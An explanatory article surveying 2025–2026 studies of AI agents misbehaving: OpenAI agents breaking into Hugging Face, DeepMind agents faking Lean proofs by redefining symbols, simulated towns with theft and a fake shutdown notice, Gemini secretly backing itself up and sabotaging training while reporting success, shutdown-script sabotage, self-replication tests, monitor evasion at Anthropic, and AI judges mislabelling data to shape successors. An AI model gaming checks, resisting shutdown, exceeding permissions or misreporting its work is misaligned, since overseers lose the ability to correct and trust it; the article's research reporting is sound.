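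**Missing safeguards.** OpenAI ran the test without the filters and system prompts (standing instructions) that its customers' agents get. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that adding the normal prompt and surrounding software for its coding agents could cut their tendency to break into outside systems by more than 99 per cent. If the number of attackers fell in proportion, there would have been about seven instead of 700. Seven agents might never have formed a working group, but one agent started the board and one found a way into Hugging Face's servers, so it is hard to predict how much the damage would have fallen.

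These explanations are mostly compatible. An agent with an impossible task had a reason to cheat, a long run gave it time to find the board, and training may have made it quick to help. OpenAI's own report makes it less convincing that the incident was, as the company says, an outlier that arose from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Agents had been leaving each other notes since May in an unrelated training task that was also impossible, and OpenAI says it is hard to ensure that every training problem has a proper solution. A company that runs tens of thousands of agents should expect some of them to get stuck on impossible tasks together.

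A direct test would give the same impossible tasks to agents with and without training in collaboration, and with and without a shared board. If agents without that training still sacrificed their chances for strangers, the training could not fully explain this behavior. The outside investigators could not run such a test because OpenAI had deactivated the research model and locked out even its own researchers.

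### How independent the investigation was

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and agreed in advance to answer seven questions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The agreed period began on 26 June, but almost all their data came from those seven days. They could not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They also could not examine how agents later broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure, a breach that continued until 19 July.

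OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited them to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. They acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

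Critics argue that a report is not independent if its subject sets the questions and can cut the text. Some want investigators of AI incidents to have powers like those of plane crash investigators. The investigators in this case think OpenAI set an excellent precedent by bringing in outsiders early and sharing so much data. Both views are reasonable, since OpenAI gave more access than it had to but still set the limits.

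Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the pieces of words that models process), so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though it was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that the act was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model lied, but they are not confident that they would have caught it. Their account may therefore be too charitable about how the agents reasoned and may make the group seem more impressive than it was.

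It is more certain who posted what. The investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that posted them. But they could do this only because OpenAI kept widening their access. The roughly 285 transcripts they had on their second visit contained only about 30 per cent of the activity related to the attack. They did not learn that agents had successfully altered records of their own actions until their third visit, when they had about 1,300 transcripts.

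## Agents that enforce rules on one another

No agent in the Hugging Face attack told a human about it. In an experiment that Google DeepMind published in September 2026, about a quarter of the agents objected when others cheated, and several tried to report it to the organisers. The objectors outnumbered the cheaters but did not stop them.

Davide Paglieri and five colleagues wanted to see how a swarm (many agents working at once and exchanging messages) would collaborate and had not planned to test honesty, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* (2026). Their paper is not yet peer reviewed, according to Le Fil IA's *Des agents IA dénoncent leurs collègues tricheurs* (2026).

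### A weak checker and a shared library

The researchers asked 100 agents to prove 71 mathematical statements, from easy exercises to conjectures that nobody has proved. According to tbreak (2026), the agents all ran on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the same core instructions, but each had its own mathematical speciality and played a researcher at a conference. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They had four channels:

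- a public board
- private messages
- a shared library, which automatically published every proof that the checker accepted
- a feedback line for bugs and grievances

The instructions forbade trying to get around the checker and threatened zero credit for it. But the checker only looked for a few banned commands, compared the theorem's wording with the original, and made sure the file ran. It did not check whether the words still meant the same thing.

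Lean lets a user redefine symbols, which can change what a statement means without changing its wording. Similarly, a student might be asked on an exam to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is a famous open problem. If the student adds a note saying that "prime" means "whole number" on this paper, the proof takes one line, but the answer is worthless.

In just under an hour, the agents honestly proved 37 of the 71 statements. Then one of them, prover-theta, got stuck and discovered the trick. Agents browsing the library for good techniques found its fake proofs, figured out how they worked and copied them. Kumari (2026) reports in *Can AI agents police each other?* that the trick later spread further through private messages. Twenty-seven minutes after the discovery, the checker had accepted proofs of all 34 remaining statements.

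### Who cheated and who objected

The researchers sorted the agents into four groups, which Clark, in *Import AI 472*, describes in detail.

| Group | Agents out of 100 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the ban and used the trick |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to use it and took action against it |
| Unaware | 62 | Never noticed it |

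Of the 38 agents that knew about the trick, 63 per cent objected. All 100 were copies of one model, so a test of a single copy would not have revealed how the group would divide. Anderson argues more generally that a group doesn't necessarily have the properties of its members.

Most of the agents that switched to cheating did so after watching others cheat. prover-mu at first feared the threat of zero credit, but when fake proofs kept passing, it concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". prover-nu tried to beat the cheaters with honest mathematics, and switched only after they took the problems it was working on. The contest's rules made this likely, because each problem closed permanently once an agent submitted an accepted proof.

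Several objectors investigated before they complained. One, prover-beta, audited the library, told three other agents that "we have been swindled", and announced in its research journal that it would stop proving theorems until someone restored integrity. Another, prover-rho, reproduced the trick in a private test, declined to submit the result, warned everyone on the public board and left. Others demanded that the organisers strip the cheaters of credit and reopen the problems. Some proposed repairs to the checker, as did two agents that had joined in the cheating.

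On OpenAI's message board, by contrast, nearly all the established agents joined the attack. The models and tasks were different, and DeepMind had explicitly banned cheating. The agents' interests also differed. Every fake proof in DeepMind's contest took a problem away from other agents that might have been working on it honestly, which gave those agents a reason to complain.

Goal competition may therefore have helped produce both the enforcement and some of the cheating. A contest in which agents could all claim credit for the same problem would help separate these effects. In such a contest, competition would have given the converts less reason to cheat, but the whistleblowers might also have paid less attention to the library's contents.

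Self-interest doesn't fully explain the objectors' behaviour, since prover-rho gained nothing by leaving and could have used the trick itself. However, the agents were playing mathematicians, who have strong norms about proof, and their instructions required genuine proofs. prover-phi also guessed that the organisers had planted the open problems to test the agents' behaviour. The experiment shows that agents can enforce a norm without being told to enforce it, but not that they would hold the same norm in a role where it mattered less.

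### Why the objectors could not stop it

The objectors had no way to dispute a proof, delete a fake one or penalise an agent, and nobody read the feedback line during the run. Even an organiser who was reading it would have had to respond within 27 minutes. The paper calls the outcome "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". That description fits the 24 objectors, but it gives the group as a whole too much credit, since 14 of the 38 agents that knew about the trick used it.

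The threatened punishment would also have been too weak even if the agents had believed in it. An agent that cannot prove a theorem gets no credit anyway, so it loses nothing if the checker rejects a fake proof. If an agent cares only about credit and has a 5 per cent chance of finding an honest proof, it does better to cheat unless the checker catches more than 95 per cent of fake proofs. A much less reliable checker would be enough if agents caught cheating also lost the credit for three earlier proofs. If *d* is the chance of being caught, cheating would then earn an average of (1 − *d*) − 3*d* credits, which is less than 0.05 once *d* is above about 24 per cent.

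The researchers propose a similar approach, drawing on Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities look after shared resources. They recommend graduated sanctions, which start small and increase with repeated offences. They also recommend that agents help set the rules and have a procedure for settling disputes.

The Next Web argues that cutting off communication would have prevented the audit but not the cheating. It is right about the audit, because the objectors found the fraud by reading the library. Its claim about the cheating is doubtful, because most of the cheaters seem to have learned the trick from others. If only prover-theta had known the trick and it had worked at the average pace of the 14 cheaters, it would have needed about six hours to fake all 34 proofs, giving people far more time to notice.

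A better argument for open channels is that agents without them may build hidden ones, as OpenAI's agents did. According to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* (2026), the paper recommends attractive, structured channels that people can monitor. But DeepMind's agents had official channels from the start, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have built their own otherwise.

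According to tbreak, the researchers say that the same split into cheaters, converts and whistleblowers appeared in independent runs. That makes it less likely that the objections were a fluke, but it doesn't show that another model would produce the same split.

### Towns with votes, energy and theft

DeepMind's agents had a single task that a better checker could have verified. Emergence AI, a New York start-up, instead put agents in simulated towns, where they had to earn a living and could pass laws. In the first version, Emergence World, each town had ten agents with assigned roles and personalities. They used a currency to buy energy and could die if they ran out. According to Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the agents had goals related to their roles, but the town had none. The agents had more than 120 software tools, some of which let them steal or commit arson. They could also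 vote to change the law, but nothing in the simulation forced them to obey it.

Four towns each ran on one model, and the fifth mixed all four. Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026), a Chinese account of the experiment, gives these results after 15 days:

| Town | Crimes | Survivors out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, all dead within 7 days |
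| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, all dead within 4 days |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

Crime does not explain which towns survived. Gemini's and Grok's towns both had about 4.6 crimes per agent per day, if we divide the total crimes by ten agents and by the number of days each town lasted. (The true rate in Grok's town was higher if some agents died early.) The Gemini agents stayed alive, while the law-abiding GPT agents starved because they discussed plans for cooperation but didn't do the work that would have earned them energy.

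The peaceful Claude town is weak evidence of successful enforcement, because it had no crimes to deal with. Its agents made 58 proposals, and 98 per cent of their votes were in favour. In the mixed town, however, Claude agents took up theft and intimidation. This suggests that a model that behaves well among its own copies may not do so among other models, although the agents may instead have been responding to a shortage of energy.

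The agents in the mixed town could vote to remove one another. One of them, Mira, allied with another Gemini agent, and the two burned down public buildings. After they fell out, Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, so the rule worked only because Mira consented to it.

### A false alarm and a vote to kill

Emergence World 2 began on 29 June 2026 with newer models and three planned attacks. Qubit's Hungarian report *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes eight towns, one for each of seven models and one mixed. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports seven towns and a 16-day trial. Under the simulation's rules, an agent that spent 24 hours without energy credits was permanently deleted. Agents could get credits by stealing or by doing work that others voted to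 recognise.

According to the Bulgarian report *Нова притеснителна симулация* ("New disturbing simulation"), the town that ran only on Grok ended on the fourth day, when its agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate. The other towns lasted more than two weeks.

On the fourth day, the researchers also sent phishing messages that offered free credits to any agent that ran the attached code. In the Gemini town, one agent identified the attack within minutes, and the community received a warning. But all ten agents encountered the attack, and one used the code to raise its bank balance. Three days later, the same agent burned down the bank because it believed that a fault in the system would then create new money. Even the agent that had identified the attack later used the attacker's style to trick others out of their credits.

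The researchers next sent a false notice, made to look as if it came from the town hall, that human lawmakers planned to shut the towns down. Agents in every surviving town reacted before checking whether it was true. The Gemini agents began amending their constitution 78 minutes later and agreed to copy themselves to another world at 8 p.m. That world did not exist, and the agents never tried to build it.

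This is weak evidence that the agents wanted to survive. An agent with a strong instrumental reason to stay switched on would first try to find out whether the threat was real and whether the escape route worked. The Gemini agents instead passed a law on "holographic preservation", which looks more like a group improvising a science-fiction story.

The DeepSeek town was the only one where an agent quickly disproved the notice. That agent took 2 hours and 45 minutes to establish that no such law had passed. Over the next five days, agents there still referred to the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries, including 56 from the agent that had published the correction.

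Barkley also reports that agents in one scenario accepted false information from other agents without verifying it and voted to "kill" one of their peers. DeepMind's objectors had evidence of cheating but, unlike these agents, had no power to act on it. Letting agents exclude one another can therefore spread the harm from a false accusation as well as limit the harm from real misconduct.

The clearest case of successful restraint came after the third attack, which leaked a tool for searching other agents' private diaries. In the Gemini town, nine agents ran 185 searches, 140 of them by one curious agent. In the GPT-5.5 town, no agent read another's notes. Six minutes after the leak, one agent there publicly promised not to look for blackmail material. Another offered two credits for proof that anyone had used leaked material in a vote or decision. The reward may have helped, but the GPT-5.5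 agents might have left the diaries alone without it.

### How much the towns can prove

Each model had only one town in each version, which is a very small sample. The ten agents in a town are not independent tests, because a theft by one can start a feud among all of them. Suppose every town had a 10 per cent chance of early collapse regardless of its model. There would then be a 57 per cent chance that at least one of eight towns collapsed early, and people would wrongly attribute the collapse to that town's model.

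Grok's two failures are better evidence than one, although they involved different versions of the model. If the single collapse in the second experiment had struck one of the eight towns at random, there would have been a one-in-eight chance of it being Grok's. The GPT-5-mini agents all died within a week but the GPT-5.5 town lasted, which is a reason not to draw firm conclusions about a developer's models.

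The assigned personalities also make the results harder to interpret. An agent that steals after being given a character, a life in a town and a tool with a theft setting may be treating the theft as part of a story. The towns began with the same ten profiles, so the profiles alone can't explain the differences between them. But some models may play their roles more dramatically than others, which could look like a difference in safety. Running the same towns several times with plain job descriptions instead of personalities would help separate these explanations.

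Emergence also has a commercial interest in the results. According to AI Engineer's *Emergence*, the company sells AI agents and software for coordinating them, with a control layer that checks agents' actions against set limits. Emergence concludes that safety should depend on limits in the surrounding system instead of on the agents' judgement, and its product provides limits of this kind. Qubit points out this interest but adds that the data are public, so others can check them. The conclusion is still reasonable, because the agent that recognised the phishing attack later copied it.

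Satya Nitta, one of the company's founders, says the agents developed language that people found hard to understand, which he considers clear evidence that they were trying to be less transparent. Some of the expressions are easy to explain and concern enforcing norms. In the Mistral town, agents used "the ledger remembers who" 4,927 times to mean that anyone who misbehaved would eventually face consequences. In the GPT town, a "clean null" meant that someone had checked and found nothing. Groups of people invent shorthand too, so new phrases alone don't show that the agents intended to hide anything. Using these phrases doesn't show that the agents behaved well either, since three Mistral agents filed the attacker's code in their long-term notes as valuable technical documentation.

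### How practices pass between agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with real email accounts and computers instead of a simulated town. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with six agents and trying to break them. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. All six used OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer. The agents could message one another on Discord, a chat service, and the paper's eleven case studies include unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another.

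This could happen through the agents' memory. An OpenClaw agent can edit its personality file, its long-term notes and the operating instructions it reads every time it acts. If one agent recommends a shortcut and another writes it into its own instructions, the second will follow the advice long after the conversation has ended. A warning can last in the same way. Before it left, prover-rho recorded the flaw in DeepMind's checker in its memory, and prover-theta had saved the same flaw as a breakthrough for future runs.

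An unsafe practice often has an advantage because it brings an immediate reward. DeepMind's library automatically published fake proofs that worked, and agents got credit for copying one but nothing for passing on a warning. In the GPT-5.5 town, by contrast, agents could earn a reward for proof of misconduct, which gave them an incentive to check on one another.

Agents also need to know whose rules to enforce. In the first case study, Natalie Shapira asked Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to keep a fictional password secret and delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After she twice approved what it called a "nuclear" option, it reset its own email setup and lost access to its mail. Ash harmed its owner's interests by enforcing a stranger's rule. The broader findings include cases where agents said they had deleted confidential information that was still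 accessible, so an agent that relies on other agents' reports to enforce rules may be misled.

The experiment can't show how common such failures are, because Shapira and colleagues wanted to establish that they exist and ignored OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people talk to the agents directly. The study is also a poor test of whether agents develop norms without human help, since people initiated most of the agents' actions and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions instead of acting on their own.

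### Visibility, memory and exclusion

DeepMind's objectors could catch the cheaters because every accepted proof was open to inspection, but 62 agents still never noticed what was happening. A notice beside each disputed proof would have reached agents just as they were about to copy it, whereas a post on the board reached only those that read the board. The DeepSeek town needed something similar, because agents had to remember the correction for themselves, and it soon had less influence than the alarm.

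Graduated sanctions punish repeat offences more severely, so they also require a record of each agent's past conduct. The record has to be tied to the right agent, because without reliable identities a cheater can start again under a new name or blame a rival. Shapira and colleagues found that people could fool agents about who was speaking, and the agents on OpenAI's board adopted cryptographic signatures after one accidentally impersonated another.

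Exclusion is the hardest form of enforcement to get right. If removing a fake proof had required a majority of all 100 DeepMind agents, the 24 objectors would have needed 27 more votes from agents that had noticed nothing, and they had less than half an hour to get them. Letting any agent remove anything would have been faster, but the 14 cheaters could then have deleted honest work. In Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, those that could exclude rivals used that power to win, and some reversed the exclusions only when they reached a truce.

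The penalty can depend on how certain the evidence is. A few complaints could suspend a proof until a person or a stronger checker has reviewed it, and the submitter could lose credit or submission rights only after that review. If the complaints are wrong, the proof can go back into the library within minutes. The agents in Emergence's town voted for a penalty that was harder to reverse.

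## What deployed systems have and what they lack

Researchers gave the agents in Emergence's simulated towns bank balances, diaries and a way to die. A chatbot that suggests a recipe has almost none of these features, and most agents in use in late 2026 fall somewhere in between. An experiment can therefore overstate the danger of a real system by giving its agents properties that the real system lacks.

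The table rates eight properties in three settings. "Present" means systems commonly have the property, "partial" means they have a weak form of it or show it only sometimes, and "absent" means there is no good evidence of it. The ratings are judgements, and several could change within months.

| Property | Ordinary chat | Deployed agents | Laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals that outlast a task | Absent | Present when an owner sets them | Present |
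| Memory between sessions | Partial | Present, mostly in files | Present |
| Money or computing power of their own | Absent | Partial, on an owner's account | Partial |
| Self-preservation | Absent | Partial, in rare incidents | Partial, varies by model and scenario |
| Ability to copy themselves | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Skill at modelling peers | Partial | Partial | Partial, better in the newest models |
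| Reliability over long tasks | Rarely needed | Partial | Partial |
| Selection among variants | Present, by people | Present, by people | Present, with AI judges taking part |

### Goals and memory kept in files

Many chatbots now keep notes about their users, but deployed agents often also have a lasting goal. The goal and the agent's record of its past work are mostly text that the model reads each time it starts.

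A goal can therefore persist without any change in the model. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the role of a research agent that had supposedly worked on a project for two months. They invented a chat history in which the agent had objected to a planned experiment and the project lead had overruled it. Gemini read the messages, adopted the objection and sabotaged the experiment.

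An owner who controls the files can end such a goal by deleting a few lines, but anyone else who can edit them can give the agent a new goal.

### Budgets and borrowed computers

Agents that run shops already spend money, and developers are quickly extending this power in finance. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* sorts more than 1,000 public connectors, which let agents use financial software, into five levels of autonomy. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new connectors increasingly let agents carry out transactions instead of only reading data. The count covers the connectors developers offered, but not how many agents used them or how much money moved through them.

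An agent of this kind spends its owner's money, and the owner can close the account. Every step it takes also uses computing power that somebody pays for and can cut off. An agent could escape this dependence by earning money its owner doesn't control or by stealing computing power. At least one report describes something similar. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a December 2025 study by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, who said an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. One case is weak evidence of a general tendency, but the agent did take a resource nobody had offered it.

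### The 2025 blackmail tests

In 2025, Anthropic put models from several companies in fictional dilemmas where an agent had a strong goal and an unethical way to protect it. In the best-known dilemma, an agent with access to a company's email learned that it was about to be replaced and that the person responsible was having an affair. Some models, including Anthropic's own, threatened to expose the affair.

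In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible explanations for Claude's behaviour: Anthropic's safety training rewarded something like blackmail, the habit carried over from other training, or the safety training left a gap. They think the gap was the main cause, because nearly all of the safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no software tools. Without relevant training, Claude seems to have read the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters do in fiction. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

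They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training. The table shows how often it misbehaved afterwards, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI declining a similar temptation | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
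| Conversations advising people who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The conversations used only a tenth as much text as the plain refusals and contained no agents. This suggests that the model learned something general about ethics rather than just how to recognise the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since misconduct stayed at 19 per cent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values.

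But a low score on the original tests can be misleading. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of those tests, its blackmail rate fell to near zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 per cent.

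### What agents protected in 2026

In their 2026 update, Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in leading models from six companies. They wrote scenarios in which another AI played the human colleagues and the computer systems. They ran each main scenario 20 times per model and used GPT-5.5 to classify the transcripts.

The clearest case of self-preservation came from a simulation modelled on the matplotlib incident. Gemini had instructions to accept a shutdown gracefully. When its operator asked it to close its open proposals and write a final post, it reasoned, "First, I need to back myself up. I can't risk being deleted." It copied its memory files to a public blog and asked readers to make further copies. After the operator told it to remove the backup, it removed the visible request and made a secret copy elsewhere. Lynch and colleagues do not report how often this behaviour occurred.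 The copies held the agent's memories, not the model itself, but another user could load such files into the same software and resume the agent's work.

More often, the agents protected something other than themselves. The experiment that Gemini sabotaged would have removed another model's ability to report on its own internal states, including any wish to withdraw its consent to training. Gemini replaced the training data with zeros, so the training ran normally but changed nothing, and then reported success. It intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 intervened secretly once. The other ten models never did in 200 runs, though many openly placed holds or changed files. Because each model had only 20 runs, one that never secretly sabotaged the work in these tests could still do so up to about 16 per cent of the time.

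Researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford told agents to switch off another system. According to a Bulgarian report, Actualno's *ИИ иска право на самозащита* ("AI wants the right to self-defence"), the agents tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3 per cent of cases, by altering the shutdown scripts or deleting important files. Sabotage was more common when more agents took part and when the shutdown looked more final.

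Critics usually object that such scenarios are contrived. Lynch and colleagues concede much of this, since they searched for failures and often tailored details to the models they were testing. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so its stated suspicion doesn't explain the sabotage, but an unstated one might. When METR assessed agents inside AI companies for its *Progress Report* (2026), it gave little weight to staged demonstrations. It knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside an artificial scenario.

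The Mythos 5 agents that hid from one another while solving mathematics problems were doing real work for Anthropic. They resisted shutdown by other agents, not by people, and were apparently trying to finish their tasks. Their behavior fits resisting as a means to finish a task better than it fits a lasting wish to survive. This suggests that an agent without a long task would have little reason to resist.

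### Whether agents can copy themselves

An agent with copies elsewhere would lose little if someone switched one of them off. UK AISI tests models' ability to copy themselves with RepliBench, a set of 20 tasks covering four stages: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining computing power, setting up a copy on it, and keeping the copy running. On 11 of the tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two leading models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to set up a copy and keep it running.

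These tasks are simplified parts of the job. AISI ran them in a sealed environment, with simulated banks and cloud providers where possible, and did not ask models to complete the whole sequence. A model with one attempt and a 60 per cent chance of passing each of the four stages would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. AISI concluded that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It also said there was "not yet evidence" of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

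In May 2026, Palisade Research published a test of the whole sequence. An agent broke into a server, copied a model's weights and supporting software onto it, started the copy and checked that it worked. The copy could then attack the next server. Live Science reports that success rates rose within a year from 6 to 81 per cent for Anthropic's models and from 0 to 33 per cent for OpenAI's. But the researchers told the agents to do this, gave them the tools and left known security holes in the servers.

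The weights in the test came to about 119 gigabytes, which would take more than two and a half hours to send over a connection of 100 megabits per second. Outside experts told Live Science that moving files this large would probably attract attention. A well-monitored company should notice the transfer, but the owner of a neglected server might not.

Anthropic said on 12 October 2026 that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out the steps needed to spread between household devices but struggled to complete the whole sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it after the researchers removed some of the security steps. Anthropic expects small models to complete the sequence on their own by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

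The cost of computing power is therefore a weaker barrier than it looks. Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă* describes how Anthropic ran one model across 15 cheap Android TV devices. It was slow but needed no data centre. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së* notes that renting ordinary servers remains harder for an agent without human help, because providers usually want a means of payment and sometimes proof of identity.

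An agent that can copy itself may still fail to spread. If each copy makes 0.8 further copies on average before someone finds it, one original leads to about five systems, including itself, before the copying stops. If each makes 1.2, the number tends to grow until defenders improve. Anthropic's forecast concerns the ability to make copies, but the growth rate also depends on how quickly people find and remove them.

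An agent may be able to hide more easily inside the company that built it. Albeu reports that Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said unauthorised copying may be more likely in systems already set up to run powerful models. Such a company has the servers and the model weights, including those of models it doesn't release.

### Agents inside AI companies

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run without people's knowledge or permission. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information about how the companies used them.

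METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The Hugging Face attack two months later largely fits this assessment, since the agents involved acted without permission for days but did not keep their access once people responded.

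A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of an AI model to test the software that monitors its agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR therefore thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they have to reason in words to do difficult tasks. This safeguard depends on that reasoning staying readable. The Mythos 5 agents weakened this safeguard when they adopted a disguised vocabulary to hide from a filter that didn't exist.

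### Reliability over long tasks

METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at tasks that needed strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of adversaries.

Checking an agent's work makes a large difference over a long task. Suppose an agent makes one important decision a day and gets 99 per cent of them right. It has a 2.6 per cent chance of getting through a year without a mistake. If a test catches 95 per cent of its mistakes and the agent can fix those, its chance of a year without an uncorrected mistake is about 83 per cent. A programmer's agent can run the program to see whether it works, but a shopkeeper's agent may not learn for months that it has chosen a bad supplier. This delay may be one reason agents still do poorly in the year-long vending simulation.

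METR found that agents had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks. Their scores therefore overstate how reliably they do honest work, and some of the agents that score highest on long tasks may be the best at faking them.

### Skill at judging other agents

Anthropic tested whether Claude models notice that another agent is lying. In each episode, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts reported on overlapping parts of that world, and one lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but it could catch the liar by comparing reports. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while accuracy for the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. A real deceiver would be harder to catch than this scripted one, because it could save its lies for the most important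 decisions.

A second test required agents to trust information that only one of them reported. Groups of four discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then chose one. For example, all four agents might know the same three strengths of the first candidate, while each also knows a different strength of the second. Each agent would start out preferring the first candidate by three strengths to one, but together they would have enough information to prefer the second by four to three.

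Mythos 5 groups voted for the better option in about 85 per cent of episodes, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for the other models. A single agent with all the facts got nearly everything right, so the difficulty was in sharing the facts and acting on them. Four agents voting at random would reach a majority for the better option 31 per cent of the time, so most groups gained little or nothing from their discussion.

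An agent trained to distrust everyone would do better on the test with the lying scout and worse on the one with the colleague who has the decisive fact. People balance trust and suspicion partly through reputations and courts, and Anthropic points out that agents lack these. More suspicion might have helped the agents on OpenAI's message board, where hundreds accepted the same mistaken belief about the scorer.

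Newer models can also avoid conflict without becoming better collaborators. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Of the five models tested, only Sonnet 5 shared files extensively and still got most of its changes accepted. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

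These results raise the question of whether social skill comes automatically with general ability. *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 41 models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. It compared their scores on ordinary problems, such as mathematics and programming, with their scores on joint planning and on questions about other people's beliefs and emotions. For Qwen models with about 8 billion parameters, accuracy on the ordinary problems rose from 23 to 64 per cent between the first and third generations, while accuracy on the questions about beliefs and emotions rose from 44 to 55 per cent.

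The models eliminated about 53 per cent of their errors on ordinary problems but only 20 per cent of their errors in understanding others, so having less room to improve at the latter doesn't explain the gap. Joint planning hardly improved, with accuracy between 20 and 35 per cent for most generations of that size. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers should train models in varied populations, because a model trained alone gets little practice with partners whose goals differ from its own.

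Mythos 5's result doesn't refute this, since Anthropic used different tests and hasn't shown which part of the training made the difference. But it shows that the poor performance of earlier models wasn't a lasting limit. Developers who want agents to collaborate can evidently improve this skill quickly.

### Selection with AI judges

Humans have so far done most of the selection among variants. But developers increasingly use language models to judge training examples for new models, so a model with preferences about its successors could influence their training through its judgments.

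Lynch and colleagues tested this with 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction to help with either mass surveillance or experiments meant to distress AI models. The judge only had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no. The researchers told the judge in one version of the prompt that Anthropic would train future models against anything labelled non-compliant, and in another that it would train them against anything labelled compliant.

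Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of cases when the truthful label would discourage refusals, and in 16.7 per cent when the wrong label would discourage them. For Opus 4.8, the rates were 74.4 and 3.3 per cent. The transcripts were the same in both cases, so the stated consequences must account for the difference. If a developer had Mythos Preview label 1,000 such refusals once each, to collect examples of what not to do, only about 144 would reach the training set.

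A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7 per cent, but in most of its other replies it refused to use the required labels. When the researchers let judges decline openly, some Claude models still gave wrong labels, in up to 26.7 per cent of cases. The stated consequences affected judges from other companies much less, but the comparison is unfair to Claude because the researchers chose subjects related to Claude models' values.

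If an AI judge chose its labels to make future models refuse mass surveillance, one could sympathise with the aim, but people reading the labels would not know that the judge had made this decision for them. People no longer do all the selecting, though selection still lacks the self-sustaining copies that the strongest form of Hendrycks's argument needs.

### What developers add and what nobody asked for

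Developers and owners give agents lasting goals, memory, tools and budgets because these make the agents useful. Developers also train agents to persist and to work with others, as OpenAI did with the research model behind the Hugging Face attack.

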